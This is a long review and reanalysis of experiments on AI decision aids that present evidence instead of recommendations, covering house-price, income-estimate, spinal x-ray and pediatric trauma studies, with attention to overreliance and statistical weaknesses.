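The display can alert users to an error when the AI is unsure, because two price bands will have similar support and a careful user can see that the choice is open. But if the AI is wrong and nearly certain, the charts will strongly favour one band and the user will have no reason to hesitate. The AI was nearly certain in three of its six errors in this study. The evidence group's advantage presumably came mainly from the other three, but the researchers report only the combined rate for all six.

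For a house like this one, the evidence-presenting design could do more harm than a recommendation. Both the explained recommendation of "medium" and the three charts give people six reasons for that wrong answer, but people who look through all the charts also see strong evidence against the right one. Miller valued opposing evidence because it helps people abandon a mistaken first idea, but here it could only have discouraged someone whose first idea was correct.

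The training may have made this worse. In the practice house with six blue bars, the model answer for the evidence group explained that participants could be confident in "medium" because every fact supported it. The misleading house had the same pattern, so participants who chose "medium" were applying what the researchers had just taught them.

It is also unclear what participants should have done instead. A house can be expensive for reasons the six facts don't cover, such as its size, and participants had no way to find out more. A doctor who doubts the evidence on a screen can examine the patient again or order another test. In the first experiment, everyone in the evidence group misjudged at least one of the six houses the AI got wrong, while at least one person in the explanation-only group misjudged none of them, perhaps by ignoring the charts.

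### No unaided group, and no experts

The study had no unaided control group, so it cannot show whether any of the three designs was better than no help. People working from the six facts alone might have matched the evidence group's estimated 7.3 correct answers, which was more than the AI's six and the four that a person would get on average by guessing. For half of the test, the researchers had deliberately chosen houses that the AI got wrong, and bad advice can easily leave people worse off than none, as it did in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Without an unaided baseline, the study also cannot show how much of the evidence group's 53% overreliance was due to the software.

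The small number of houses is another reason for caution. All participants judged the same 12, and the statistical tests allow for chance differences between participants but not between houses. The AI was wrong about six of the houses, so each error accounts for a sixth of the overreliance rate. Six different errors, with more or fewer misleading cases among them, could have changed the gap between the designs considerably.

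Le and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset with only three possible answers, and that experts might use such an aid differently from lay people. The participants were members of the public with £2 at stake, not the users Miller had in mind, and presumably few had strong opinions about property in Iowa. With just three price bands, the software also did not need to narrow down the options, which is the first step in Miller's proposal. The same team later tried its design on skin cancer diagnosis.

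Kornowicz, who was preparing his own experiment when these results appeared, thought the price bands were too subjective. He also found in a pretest that people did not understand this kind of bar chart well, and he added written descriptions to his own display. If participants in the house-price study had the same difficulty, it probably mattered most in the explanation-only and evidence groups, because only the recommendation group saw the AI's answer in words.

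## Income estimates: a second experiment finds no gain, 2024

Jaroslaw Kornowicz of Paderborn University in Germany tested Miller's proposal in October 2024, and the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* published the study the following year. Kornowicz preregistered the experiment, filing his plan before he collected any data. None of his three predictions held: that people with on-demand evidence would make the best decisions, take the longest and report the highest workload.

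### The task and the five groups

The 375 participants lived in Germany and were recruited through Prolific. Each read about four people, one at a time, drawn at random from 20 whom Kornowicz had selected from a large German household survey. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each person, including age, sex, height, education, part-time work, sick days, smoking, interest in politics and satisfaction with life. They then used a slider, which started at 50%, to state the probability that the person's net income was above the German median, which the instructions gave as €1,615 a month. They did not find out how they had done until the end.

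The experiment used few cases and high pay because Miller's proposal is meant for infrequent, important decisions. Participants received £3 plus a bonus based on their Brier score, from nothing at 0.25 or worse to £6 for a perfect score. The average bonus was £1.79.

The lower limit on the bonus slightly weakens the incentive to answer honestly. A participant with no idea about any of the four people would earn nothing by truthfully answering 50% each time, but would have a one in 16 chance of getting all four right and earning £6 by answering 0% or 100% at random. The rule applied to every group, so it does not favour any design, but it may have encouraged extreme guesses and made the scores noisier.

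| Group | Participants | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | None |
| Recommendation only | 77 | The AI's probability, such as 73% |
| Evidence only | 64 | All the arguments for and against a high income, side by side |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | The AI's probability, with the same arguments below it |
| On-demand evidence | 91 | Two buttons, one for the arguments in favour and one for those against |

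Another 64 people started the study but failed the comprehension questions, withdrew or left out a required answer. Kornowicz does not report which groups they came from.

The evidence-only and on-demand groups both used a design that presents evidence, so the experiment can separate the effect of withholding the answer from the effect of putting the evidence behind buttons. The recommendation was a probability, which showed people how sure the AI was. Anyone who copied it would, on average, get the AI's Brier score.

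### How the AI's arguments were made

The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up a contribution from each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. Kornowicz tried more complex models, but they were not significantly better. To turn the model into arguments he used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 for dividing a model's output among its inputs. For a logistic regression, the usual calculation is short:

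SHAP value = weight of the characteristic × (this person's value − the average value)

log [p ÷ (1 − p)] = starting value + sum of all the SHAP values

Here p is the AI's probability of a high income, and the starting value is the model's result for someone who is average in every respect. As a made-up example, suppose a university degree has a weight of 1.2 and 30% of people have one. Having a degree then contributes 1.2 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.84, and not having one contributes 1.2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.36. If the starting value is zero, which means a 50% probability, and a person's 20 SHAP values add up to +1, the AI's probability is 73%.

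Characteristics with positive values became arguments for a high income, and those with negative values became arguments against it. Each set had its own bar chart, with a paragraph below it in which GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, put the numbers into words.

A published screenshot shows how hard it was to get from these arguments to a probability. The AI gave the person in this example a 73% chance of a high income. The text lists nine arguments against, including youth, smoking and the lack of a degree, and eight in favour, including being male, being tall and not working part-time. It describes about the same number as strong on each side, so someone relying on the text alone would probably estimate about 50%. The bars gave more precise information, but they showed rescaled values, and the instructions did not explain how to convert them into a percentage. People who saw the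 recommendation were given the percentage.

The text may also have contained mistakes. It counts being divorced against this person and being married in their favour. Unless the data include past divorces, one of these is wrong, perhaps because the language model misread "not divorced".

### Scores, time and workload

| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Standard deviation of the scores | Seconds per case | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
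|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.200 | 0.098 | 41 | 0.26 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 0.098 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 0.090 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 0.115 | 57 | 0.27 |
| On-demand evidence | 0.230 | 0.139 | 52 | 0.28 |

The on-demand group, which Kornowicz had expected to do best, had the worst average, but the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). The AI alone scored 0.178 on the 20 people, and only the recommendation-only group averaged better. Every group's average was better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, but about a quarter of individual participants did not beat it.

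All three groups offered evidence took significantly longer than the control and recommendation-only groups, by 10 to 16 seconds per case. The on-demand group was slightly faster than the two groups that saw the evidence automatically, but the difference was not significant. In a later experiment by Benk and Miller, there was again no difference in Brier scores, and people who had evidence without a recommendation took the longest to decide.

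Workload did not differ significantly. Kornowicz suggests that the extra time, about a minute in total over only four cases, was too short to feel tiring. Participants filled in the questionnaire once, at the end.

### Who opened the evidence

Each person in the on-demand group could open eight sets of arguments, two for each of the four cases. Of the 91 participants, 57 (62.6%) opened all eight. The other 34 were spread fairly evenly from zero to seven.

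Kornowicz takes this as a sign of superficial engagement, but the rate is high compared with other studies of optional help. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how many people pressed the button in their meal experiment. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants had to type a code to see an AI's advice. They tried in 54% of rounds when the code had four characters and 42% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice in these rounds. People check even less in ordinary life. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. The Decoder's headline was *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Kornowicz's participants had a bonus at stake and little else to do, so the rate at work may be lower than their 62.6%.

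*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) asked nine users of a tutoring program why they had not opened its optional explanations. Four saw no need for them, three had not noticed the button, and two did not want to be distracted. Showing the first page of the explanation automatically increased their use. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that people are less inclined to check a language model's sources when it also provides an explanation, especially one they consider good.

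People who opened the evidence did not necessarily read it. Most people in Kornowicz's on-demand group clicked the two buttons within a few seconds of each other, but the arguments stayed on the screen, so they could have read them afterwards. The decision times are better evidence. In English translation, the text in the screenshot is about 220 words long, which takes most people close to a minute to read. The evidence-only group spent only 15 seconds longer on each case than the control group, and the on-demand group spent 10 seconds longer. They must have skimmed the arguments, skipped the text and looked at the bars, or read the arguments instead of the original 20 facts.

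*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked for this kind of skimming by placing an attention test inside an AI explanation, and found that the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail. But the test was well hidden in the easiest task, and the AI always agreed with the answer the participant had already chosen, so participants had little reason to read on.

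### Did the AI do some of people's thinking?

After the last case, participants described in their own words how they had made their estimates. Kornowicz classified these descriptions with help from GPT-4o.

| Group | Mentioned at least one characteristic | Average number mentioned | Mentioned the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 92% | 3.1 | not applicable |
| Recommendation only | 66% | 2.0 | 38% |
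| Evidence only | 59% | 1.7 | 50% |
| Recommendation and evidence | 51% | 1.9 | 53% |
| On-demand evidence | 55% | 1.6 | 51% |

All four groups with AI help mentioned significantly fewer characteristics than the control group. Kornowicz thinks this may be cognitive offloading, or handing over part of one's thinking to a tool. His doctoral dissertation, *Human Integration in AI* (2025), gives overreliance as another possible explanation. If he is right, withholding the recommendation did not do what Miller hoped, because people who saw only evidence seem to have relied on the AI about as much as the other groups with AI help.

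The descriptions are weak evidence for this. People in the control group could write only about the characteristics, while a person with AI help could write "I weighed the arguments for and against", which mentions no characteristic but may refer to all of them, since every argument was about one. The question was also open-ended, with no minimum length, so a mention of the AI may have replaced another sentence about age or education.

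The timing does not clearly support offloading either. People who let a tool do their thinking should often finish sooner, but the recommendation-only group took as long as the control group. A better test would record which facts people look at before they answer, or later take the AI away and see whether they do worse than people who never had it.

Offloading the estimate to the AI would not necessarily have lowered anyone's score. The recommendation-only group had the best average score, and a person who set the slider to the AI's number would, on average, have done slightly better than the control group.

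### How much the null result rules out

This AI could not have improved people's decisions much. Copying it would have lowered the control group's Brier score from 0.200 to 0.178, a gain of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Kornowicz chose his sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so he could easily have missed a gain this small. He points out that his AI was right about 15 of the 20 people, and that this 75% accuracy is typical of such experiments. But the possible gain depends on how much better the AI is than the people using it. The AI in the meal experiment was just as accurate, while the people it helped picked the right ingredient only 42% of the time on their own.

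Participants may have had little to learn from the AI because they already knew what to look for. They most often mentioned education, age and part-time work, which were all among the five characteristics that influenced the model most. The main exception was life satisfaction, the fourth most mentioned characteristic, which had little influence on the model.

The overall p-value of 0.154 also makes the groups look more alike than they were. Kornowicz applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests because more tests mean more chances of a false positive. He does not give that number, but if it was three, one for each prediction, the uncorrected value was about 0.05. His test also compared the ranks of the scores rather than their averages, so very bad scores counted for less. A standard comparison of averages (an analysis of variance), calculated from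 the published figures without correction, gives a p-value of about 0.02.

If there was a real difference, however, it probably went against on-demand evidence. The largest gap was between that group and the recommendation-only group, and dividing it by the typical spread of scores within the two groups gives its size in standard deviations:

Typical spread = √[(76 × 0.098² + 90 × 0.139²) ÷ 166] = 0.122

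Standardised gap = (0.230 − 0.173) ÷ 0.122 = 0.47

The numbers 76 and 90 are the group sizes minus one, and 166 is their sum. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one, so a gap of 0.47 in favour of the recommendation would matter in practice if it were real.

The gap of 0.057 between the designs with the best and worst averages is only suggestive, because this pair was picked out of ten possible pairs after the results were known. Even if all five designs worked equally well, the best and worst of five groups this size would differ by about 0.03 on average by chance, roughly half the gap found here. A gap as large as 0.057 would still be unusual, but the true difference is probably smaller than 0.47 standard deviations. Kornowicz did not test individual pairs on this measure, because the overall test had found no significant difference.

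The gap also combines the effects of two design changes. Replacing the recommendation with visible evidence accounts for 0.012 of it, and putting that evidence behind buttons accounts for the other 0.045. The buttons seem unlikely to have done that much harm. The 57 people who opened everything had the same information as the evidence-only group. If they matched that group's average of 0.185, the other 34 must have averaged about 0.31, which is much worse than the control group, which had no AI. Leaving evidence unopened should not make people worse at estimating incomes than having no AI. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to chance, since each person's score rests on only four cases. Kornowicz does not report separate scores for the people who opened all the evidence and those who did not.

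Based on the averages and spreads, on-demand evidence could plausibly have improved the Brier score by about 0.01 at most compared with no AI help, and could have worsened it by as much as 0.07. This is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit from that version of the design, at least for this task and these users. The effect of visible evidence is much less certain. It could range from an improvement of 0.05 to a worsening of 0.02 compared with no help, and from an improvement of 0.02 to a worsening of 0.04 compared with the recommendation alone.

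Kornowicz did not measure overreliance, the problem Miller most wanted to solve. He explains in his dissertation that the experiment was about the quality of decisions, so he did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's help. He could still have counted how often participants ended up on the same side of 50% as the AI when it was wrong, but the paper does not report this. The figure would have been imprecise, because the AI was wrong about only five of the 20 people. Participants saw an average of one mistake each, and more than a quarter would have seen none.

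## Doctors shown competing explanations for rival diagnoses, 2024 to 2025

The house-price and income experiments tested members of the public. Federico Cabitza, Caterina Fregosi and colleagues at the University of Milano-Bicocca tried a related design on doctors, who looked at spinal x-rays and decided whether a vertebra was fractured. The software gave an explanation supporting each answer and recommended neither. In two small studies, published in 2024 and 2025, the explanations did not make doctors less accurate and may have made some more accurate. Neither study included a group that received a recommendation.

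### A case for each answer

Both studies followed the same steps for each x-ray:

1. The doctor examines the x-ray without help, answers "fracture" or "no fracture", and rates their confidence.
2. The software displays material that supports "fracture" and material that supports "no fracture".
3. The doctor keeps or changes the answer and rates their confidence again.

Asking for an answer first is one of the forcing techniques that Buçinca and colleagues used in their meal experiment. It keeps the software from influencing the doctor's initial judgement and gives researchers an unaided answer to compare with the final one.

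Cabitza's group calls this a "judicial" protocol because the doctor weighs two opposing cases, as a judge does. It counts as an evidence-presenting design because it withholds the AI's answer. In Miller's proposal, a weak diagnosis would have little evidence for it and a lot against it, whereas the judicial protocol presents a case for every diagnosis, however weak. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi calls these explanations "perorative", meaning they are designed to persuade and need not be factual.

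When there are only two possible answers, the two formats can contain much the same information but give different impressions of its strength. Two equally forceful arguments make a clear case look uncertain, and a doctor who was right at first may start to doubt. But a judicial system always includes an argument for the right answer, even when the AI is confidently wrong. In the house-price study, an argument for a high price might have helped people with the misleading house.

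### Past patients as evidence

The first study in *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) used earlier patients' x-rays as the arguments. Ten orthopaedic spine specialists and six residents each read 18 x-rays, making 288 decisions in all. After a doctor gave a first answer, the software searched its archive of diagnosed x-rays and showed the two most similar ones that agreed with the answer and the most similar one that did not.

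The published percentages imply the counts for specialists and residents in this table.

| | Specialists (10) | Residents (6) | All doctors (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 180 | 108 | 288 |
| Right at first | 137 (76%) | 90 (83%) | 227 (79%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Right at the end | 145 (81%) | 88 (81%) | 233 (81%) |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not a significant difference (p = .53). The researchers' test treated the first and final answers as if they came from different doctors. A test better suited to paired answers uses only the 16 changes. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen by chance about 21% of the time, so the result still isn't significant. The plausible range for the true effect runs from a loss of about half a percentage point to a gain of about five, and it would be wider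 if the calculation accounted for all the decisions coming from only 16 doctors and 18 x-rays.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The reported rates imply that half of the x-rays showed a fracture. Doctors ended up with one more correct answer on the x-rays with fractures and five more on those without. Cabitza and colleagues point out that missing a fracture is much more serious than diagnosing one that isn't there, because the patient may go untreated, whereas further scans would correct a false alarm.

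The paper also contains more favourable statistics that do not fit these counts. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that the system prevented one mistake in every six aided diagnoses by specialists. That would be 30 mistakes in 180 decisions, but specialists corrected only ten and made two new ones, a net gain of eight, or one in about 22. The researchers used a formula to convert an effect size, which measured differences between doctors' average scores, into a number of decisions. They also report a significant benefit based on an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer with and without the aid. The counts in the table give an odds ratio of 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.71. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so this interval is compatible with either benefit or harm.

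Doctors liked the aid more than its effect on accuracy would suggest. They rated its usefulness after every decision on a four-point scale, and 62% of the ratings were in the upper half. They found it more useful on x-rays they considered difficult.

Doctors' average confidence did not increase significantly (p = .176), but when they changed their rating, they raised it about twice as often as they lowered it. The figures imply 64 increases and about 33 decreases. Only about six of the increases came with a change of diagnosis, so in the rest doctors became surer of the diagnosis they already had.

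That is helpful if the first answer was right, as it usually was, but the display favoured the doctor's first answer even when it was wrong. Each doctor saw two spines that matched their answer, fractured or intact, and one that did not, so two doctors who disagreed about the same x-ray could both take the extra match as support. Cabitza and colleagues do not report separately how confidence changed on right and wrong answers, which would show whether the aid made doctors better at judging their own reliability.

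A similar-looking patient can also be misleading. One x-ray in the study showed a fracture that is hard to detect without a more detailed scan, and its closest matches in the archive had no fracture. Another x-ray showed no fracture, but its closest match had one. The matches were real patients with known diagnoses, so the evidence was accurate but suggested the wrong diagnosis.

### Heat maps for both answers

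The second study showed doctors heat maps instead of past patients. The maps colour the parts of an x-ray that support an answer. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested what they call "Judicial AI" on eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists who specialise in bones and muscles. Each doctor read 18 x-rays chosen for their difficulty. After giving a first answer, the doctor saw one map for "fracture" and one for "no fracture", and could then revise the diagnosis.

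The main result was that the maps did not reduce doctors' accuracy by more than a margin the researchers considered acceptable (non-inferiority test, p < .001). A loss of accuracy was a reasonable concern, since two contradictory arguments could have confused the doctors.

Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = .045). Confidence also rose on complex cases (p = .034). Less experienced doctors became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate, which is worrying if the pattern is real. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that interpreting two explanations may have overloaded these doctors.

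The subgroup result is weak evidence. Its p-value of .045 is just under the usual .05 threshold, and dividing doctors by experience and x-rays by complexity creates four combinations to test. If the aid had no effect and the researchers tested all four, they would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one false positive. They describe the study as exploratory, so the finding is best treated as a hypothesis to test again.

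The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers report an "overall accuracy increase of 0.24". This presumably refers to experienced doctors on complex cases, because a gain of 24 percentage points over all 288 decisions would have produced a p-value far below .045. Fregosi puts the gain for experienced doctors at 0.99 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.47). An interval that far from zero would normally correspond to a p-value well below .001, so the interval and the published p-value probably come from different calculations.

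Fregosi also reports that 57% of participants rated the support as useful, significantly more than half (p = .015). With 16 participants, the closest possible result is nine, or 56%, which would be far from significant, so the 57% must refer to the 288 individual ratings. Each doctor gave 18 ratings, so a few enthusiastic doctors could have produced the majority.

### What a heat map can argue

Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) explain how to make such maps in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*. Five of these researchers also worked on the Judicial AI study. The team trained a neural network on x-ray images from 151 patients and gave it two outputs, "fracture" and "no fracture". To make a map for one output, they multiplied the network's activity in each part of the image by how much a small change in that activity would affect the output.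 The parts with the highest results did the most to support that answer.

This works better for "fracture" than for "no fracture". A doctor can check whether the bone is broken at a highlighted spot, but the absence of a fracture has no location. Pe and colleagues expected the "no fracture" maps to highlight areas unrelated to the injury, which would draw the doctor's attention away from it.

The maps may also reveal the AI's answer. In one of Pe and colleagues' two versions, the size of the highlighted area was related to the network's confidence. A doctor who noticed this could compare the two maps and guess which answer had the higher confidence. If that happened in a study, the display would work partly as a recommendation.

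The maps' accuracy is hard to judge. Four radiologists marked where they thought the fractures were, and the best set of "fracture" maps covered only 31% of the area in their combined markings. But the radiologists' agreement with each other scored only 0.025, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. Pe and colleagues conclude that an AI can be useful without matching clinicians' opinions, and that researchers still need to test whether judicial protocols improve diagnosis.

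### Compared with the doctor's own first answer

Both studies compared each doctor's final answer with the same doctor's first answer. This leaves out two comparisons that matter.

Doctors who examine an x-ray again may notice something they missed, even if the software shows them nothing new. In the 2024 study, doctors changed only 16 of 288 answers, and they might have made some of those changes anyway. A control group that reconsidered its answers without new information from the software would show how many.

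Nobody in the group's two x-ray studies received a recommendation, so the studies cannot show how competing explanations compare with one. A doctor who was right 79% of the time alone and 81% with competing explanations might have reached 85% with a recommendation, or 75% if the AI was often wrong. The studies also cannot show whether judicial protocols reduce overreliance, which is largely why the group proposed them. A trauma experiment published by other researchers in 2025 did compare clinicians with and without a recommendation.

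Even a lower rate of overreliance than in earlier experiments would be hard to interpret, because making people answer first can reduce overreliance without competing explanations, as it did in the meal experiment. A fair comparison would have to ask both groups for a first answer.

The 2024 results also show that doctors kept 50 of their 61 wrong answers after seeing the similar patients. People may defend an answer once they commit to it, and Cabitza and colleagues suspect that this fixation explains why the residents gained nothing. Preventing people from copying the AI has limited value if they keep their own wrong answers.

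### Experienced and less experienced doctors

In both studies, experienced doctors seem to have benefited more. In the 2024 study, specialists made ten good changes and two bad ones, while residents made one good change and three bad ones. Yet residents rated the aid as significantly more useful than specialists did. Asking doctors which aid they prefer would therefore be a poor way to find out which one helps them.

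However, the specialists had more room to improve because they were less accurate than the residents to begin with, perhaps because the residents took the task more seriously. Residents spent about 15% longer on it and competed informally with one another. Specialists also corrected a larger share of their wrong answers, 10 of 43 (23%) compared with one of 18 (6%) for residents, but with so few corrections the gap could easily be due to chance.

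The 2024 study can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of starting with a lower score, because the more experienced group, which gained most, was also the less accurate one. *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026) tested nine ways of combining the answers of 16 radiologists and a simulated AI on spinal x-rays. The less proficient radiologists gained most, while the proficient ones gained little and sometimes did worse. This is consistent with the 2024 Judicial AI results if the groups are compared by accuracy rather than experience.

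The tasks also differed. Cabitza used set procedures to combine the answers, so a weak reader could benefit from a good AI without having to judge its arguments. With competing explanations, the doctor has to decide which one to believe, which requires the skill a weak reader lacks. This would explain why less experienced doctors gained less from Judicial AI, but neither x-ray study tested this directly.

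### Two comparisons without published results

Cabitza's group has designed two studies that compare a judicial protocol with a recommendation. For both, only the protocol has been published.

*A Frictional Design Approach*, a 2024 workshop paper by Fregosi and Cabitza, describes a two-arm experiment on hate speech rather than medicine. Participants decide whether 30 sentences from social media are hate speech, giving a first answer and a confidence rating. One group then sees the software's classification. The other sees two written arguments, one for "hate speech" in a red box and one against it in a blue box. Half of the second group sees the boxes in the opposite order, in case people favour whatever is on the left.

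Because both groups answer first, this design avoids the main weakness of the x-ray studies. But only one group reads arguments, while the other sees the software's classification without an explanation. If the groups' results differ, the cause could be the arguments or the absence of a recommendation. A third group, given a recommendation and an argument for it, would help separate these causes. Fregosi and Cabitza also acknowledge that one argument may be more convincing than the other even when it is wrong.

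*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a later study, again about diagnosis, that was still collecting data. Medical students and clinicians in Milan read ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and choose between two diagnoses for each. For the first five cases, a simulated AI recommends one diagnosis and explains why. For the other five, participants see a persuasive argument for each diagnosis. One randomly chosen group is told that a single system produced both arguments, and the other that two rival systems did. Unlike in the x-ray studies, participants see the AI's output before they answer.

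Fregosi expects the recommendation to produce higher accuracy because it is less ambiguous and takes less effort to use. Miller predicts the opposite. Fregosi does expect competing arguments to make people more confident and to strengthen their sense that the decision is their own. To measure this, the researchers wrote a 22-item questionnaire on how far participants felt the system steered them, whether the decision felt like theirs, and how responsible they felt for it. A doctor may reasonably value these things, but they are separate from accuracy.

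Her prediction about accuracy will be hard to test with this study. Everyone uses the recommendation first, so practice or fatigue could affect the results for the competing arguments, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. The cases are also in a fixed order, so the recommendation always comes with the same five. If those cases are easier, the recommendation will look better than it is. Fregosi planned for the simulated AI to be right 80% of the time, or in four of five cases, so each participant's overreliance would be measured on a single case. Random assignment protects only the comparison between one system and two, and both of those groups see competing arguments.

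## Trauma care and skin cancer: clinicians with and without a recommendation, 2025

The x-ray studies had no group that received a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) included one in its test of an aid for treating badly injured children. Clinicians made better decisions with a summary of the patient's condition and a recommendation than with no AI. The summary alone made no significant difference. But the direct comparison between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation was inconclusive, and the summary was not quite the kind of evidence Miller had in mind.

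### Twelve emergencies against the clock

When an injured child reaches an emergency department, the team leader usually stands at the foot of the bed, listens to reports from the ambulance crew and the person examining the child, and quickly decides on treatment. Mastrianni and colleagues recreated this with 12 videos of real cases from Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C. In each video, a voice described the accident, the ambulance care and the examination results while a monitor showed the child's vital signs. The descriptions lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

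The researchers analysed two decisions per case: whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. They chose difficult cases, in which a statistical model put the risk for at least one of these treatments near the borderline. For transfusions, the correct answer was the one two physicians had independently reached from the child's records. For brain surgery, it was whether surgeons had operated, which is a weaker standard because surgeons can make the wrong decision.

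The 35 participants came from six American hospital systems. Twenty, most of them residents, worked in surgery, and the rest worked in emergency medicine or critical care. Each participant worked under all three conditions, in an order that varied between groups.

| Condition | Cases | What the screen added |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | Nothing |
| Summary | 3 | The findings, as the voice reported them, with abnormal values and changes highlighted |
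| Summary and recommendation | 6 | The same summary, then a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had finished |

The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, three of them wrong, and the wrong ones all concerned borderline decisions. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. One participant had trouble with the videos, so the analysis covers 816 decisions by the other 34.

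### Accuracy under the three conditions

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | .01 |
| Summary alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | .33 |
| Summary and recommendation, against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | .15 |

Participants were right about 56% of the time without AI and about 64% of the time with the summary and recommendation; the second figure is calculated from the published counts. The odds ratios adjust for decision difficulty and other factors, so they do not convert exactly into these percentages. For borderline decisions alone, the odds ratio for the summary and recommendation compared with no AI was higher, at 2.23.

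The results don't establish that the recommendation helped, although only the condition that included it did significantly better than no AI. The last row of the table shows the direct test of its effect, and the difference could be due to chance. Even without the correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value would be about .075. The confidence interval runs from almost no difference to a doubling of the odds of a correct decision.

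The effect of the summary alone is just as uncertain. For clinicians who are right 56% of the time without help, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 50% to 72% with the summary, so the summary could have lowered accuracy somewhat or raised it a great deal.

### Most answers came before the recommendation

Participants often answered while the voice was still speaking. In about half of the decisions, they chose their first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. They changed only 11% of their first answers.

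This matters most in the recommendation condition, because the recommendation appeared only at the end of the description. According to the published counts, participants had already chosen their final answer by then in 328 of the 408 decisions (80%). In 134 of those, they had moved on to the next case and never saw the recommendation.

The recommendation cannot directly explain all of the improvement. Final answers given during the description, while the two displays were still identical, were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% of the time with the summary alone. Part of this gap arises because participants changed a wrong early answer 16 times after seeing the recommendation, which removed those answers from the early group. Including them lowers the 64% to about 61%. The remaining six points may be due to chance, easier cases, or participants paying more attention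 when they expected a recommendation.

Those 16 corrections are 4% of the decisions, or about half of the eight-point improvement over no AI. Participants also gave 35 correct first answers after a recommendation appeared, though they would presumably have got many of these right anyway.

The counts also allow an estimate of reliance for the recommendations that participants stayed long enough to see.

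| Recommendation on screen | Decisions | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 203 | 132 | 69 | 2 |
| Wrong | 71 | 36 | 34 | 1 |

Overreliance was 48% (34 of 71), but there is little sign that the wrong recommendations misled anyone. Participants had chosen 26 of those 34 wrong answers before they saw the recommendation, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice. Clinicians without AI were wrong about 44% of the time, on a mix of cases that included easier decisions.

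Participants underrelied on correct recommendations in 69 of 203 decisions (34%). In 51 of those 69, they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. As in the 2024 x-ray study, people who had already committed to an answer were hard to persuade to change it, so an aid shown after that point may have little effect, whatever it shows.

### A summary is not evidence for and against

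Mastrianni and colleagues place their summary and Miller's proposal in the same broad category, "information-driven support". Both withhold the AI's answer, but they do different amounts of work for the user. In a fictional example, a car knocked an eight-year-old unconscious, and the child has since woken up.

| Display | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Summary | Heart rate 140, high and rising. Blood pressure 84, low and falling. Awake. Pupils normal. Abdomen soft |
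| Evidence for and against each treatment | Transfusion. For: fast heart rate, falling blood pressure. Against: soft abdomen, no visible bleeding |
| | Brain surgery. For: lost consciousness at the scene. Against: awake now, normal pupils |

The summary lists the findings and marks the abnormal ones. The clinician still has to work out which treatment each finding is relevant to, whether it counts for or against that treatment, and how strongly. An evidence-presenting design does this for the clinician. It also draws attention to normal findings, which can be the best reason not to operate but are easy to miss on a screen that highlights abnormal ones.

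While designing the aid, the researchers showed nine emergency physicians several mock-ups, including one closer to Miller's display that separated the information for an intervention from the information against it. The physicians were judging how quickly they could read the screen in a crowded room, and six of the nine preferred mock-ups that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time. The final display followed that preference, so the experiment never tested the layout that separated the information for and against.

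Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the summary did not lead participants to question their first ideas as a conflicting recommendation did, and that another kind of information might. Miller's proposal includes evidence against the user's own hypothesis for this purpose. The summary left that evidence out, so its weak result is not a failure of Miller's design.

In the study, experienced and trainee clinicians who received a summary with recommendations did better than clinicians with no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The experiment provides no evidence that these clinicians would have done better with the summary alone. It had no condition with a recommendation alone, so we can't tell from it what the summary contributed.

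### The effect of time pressure

Miller proposed his approach for decisions that leave time to explore the options, and a trauma team has very little time. People in a hurry tend to recognise a familiar pattern and act on it instead of comparing alternatives. This is often right in an emergency department, but it makes people more likely to look only for evidence that fits their first idea.

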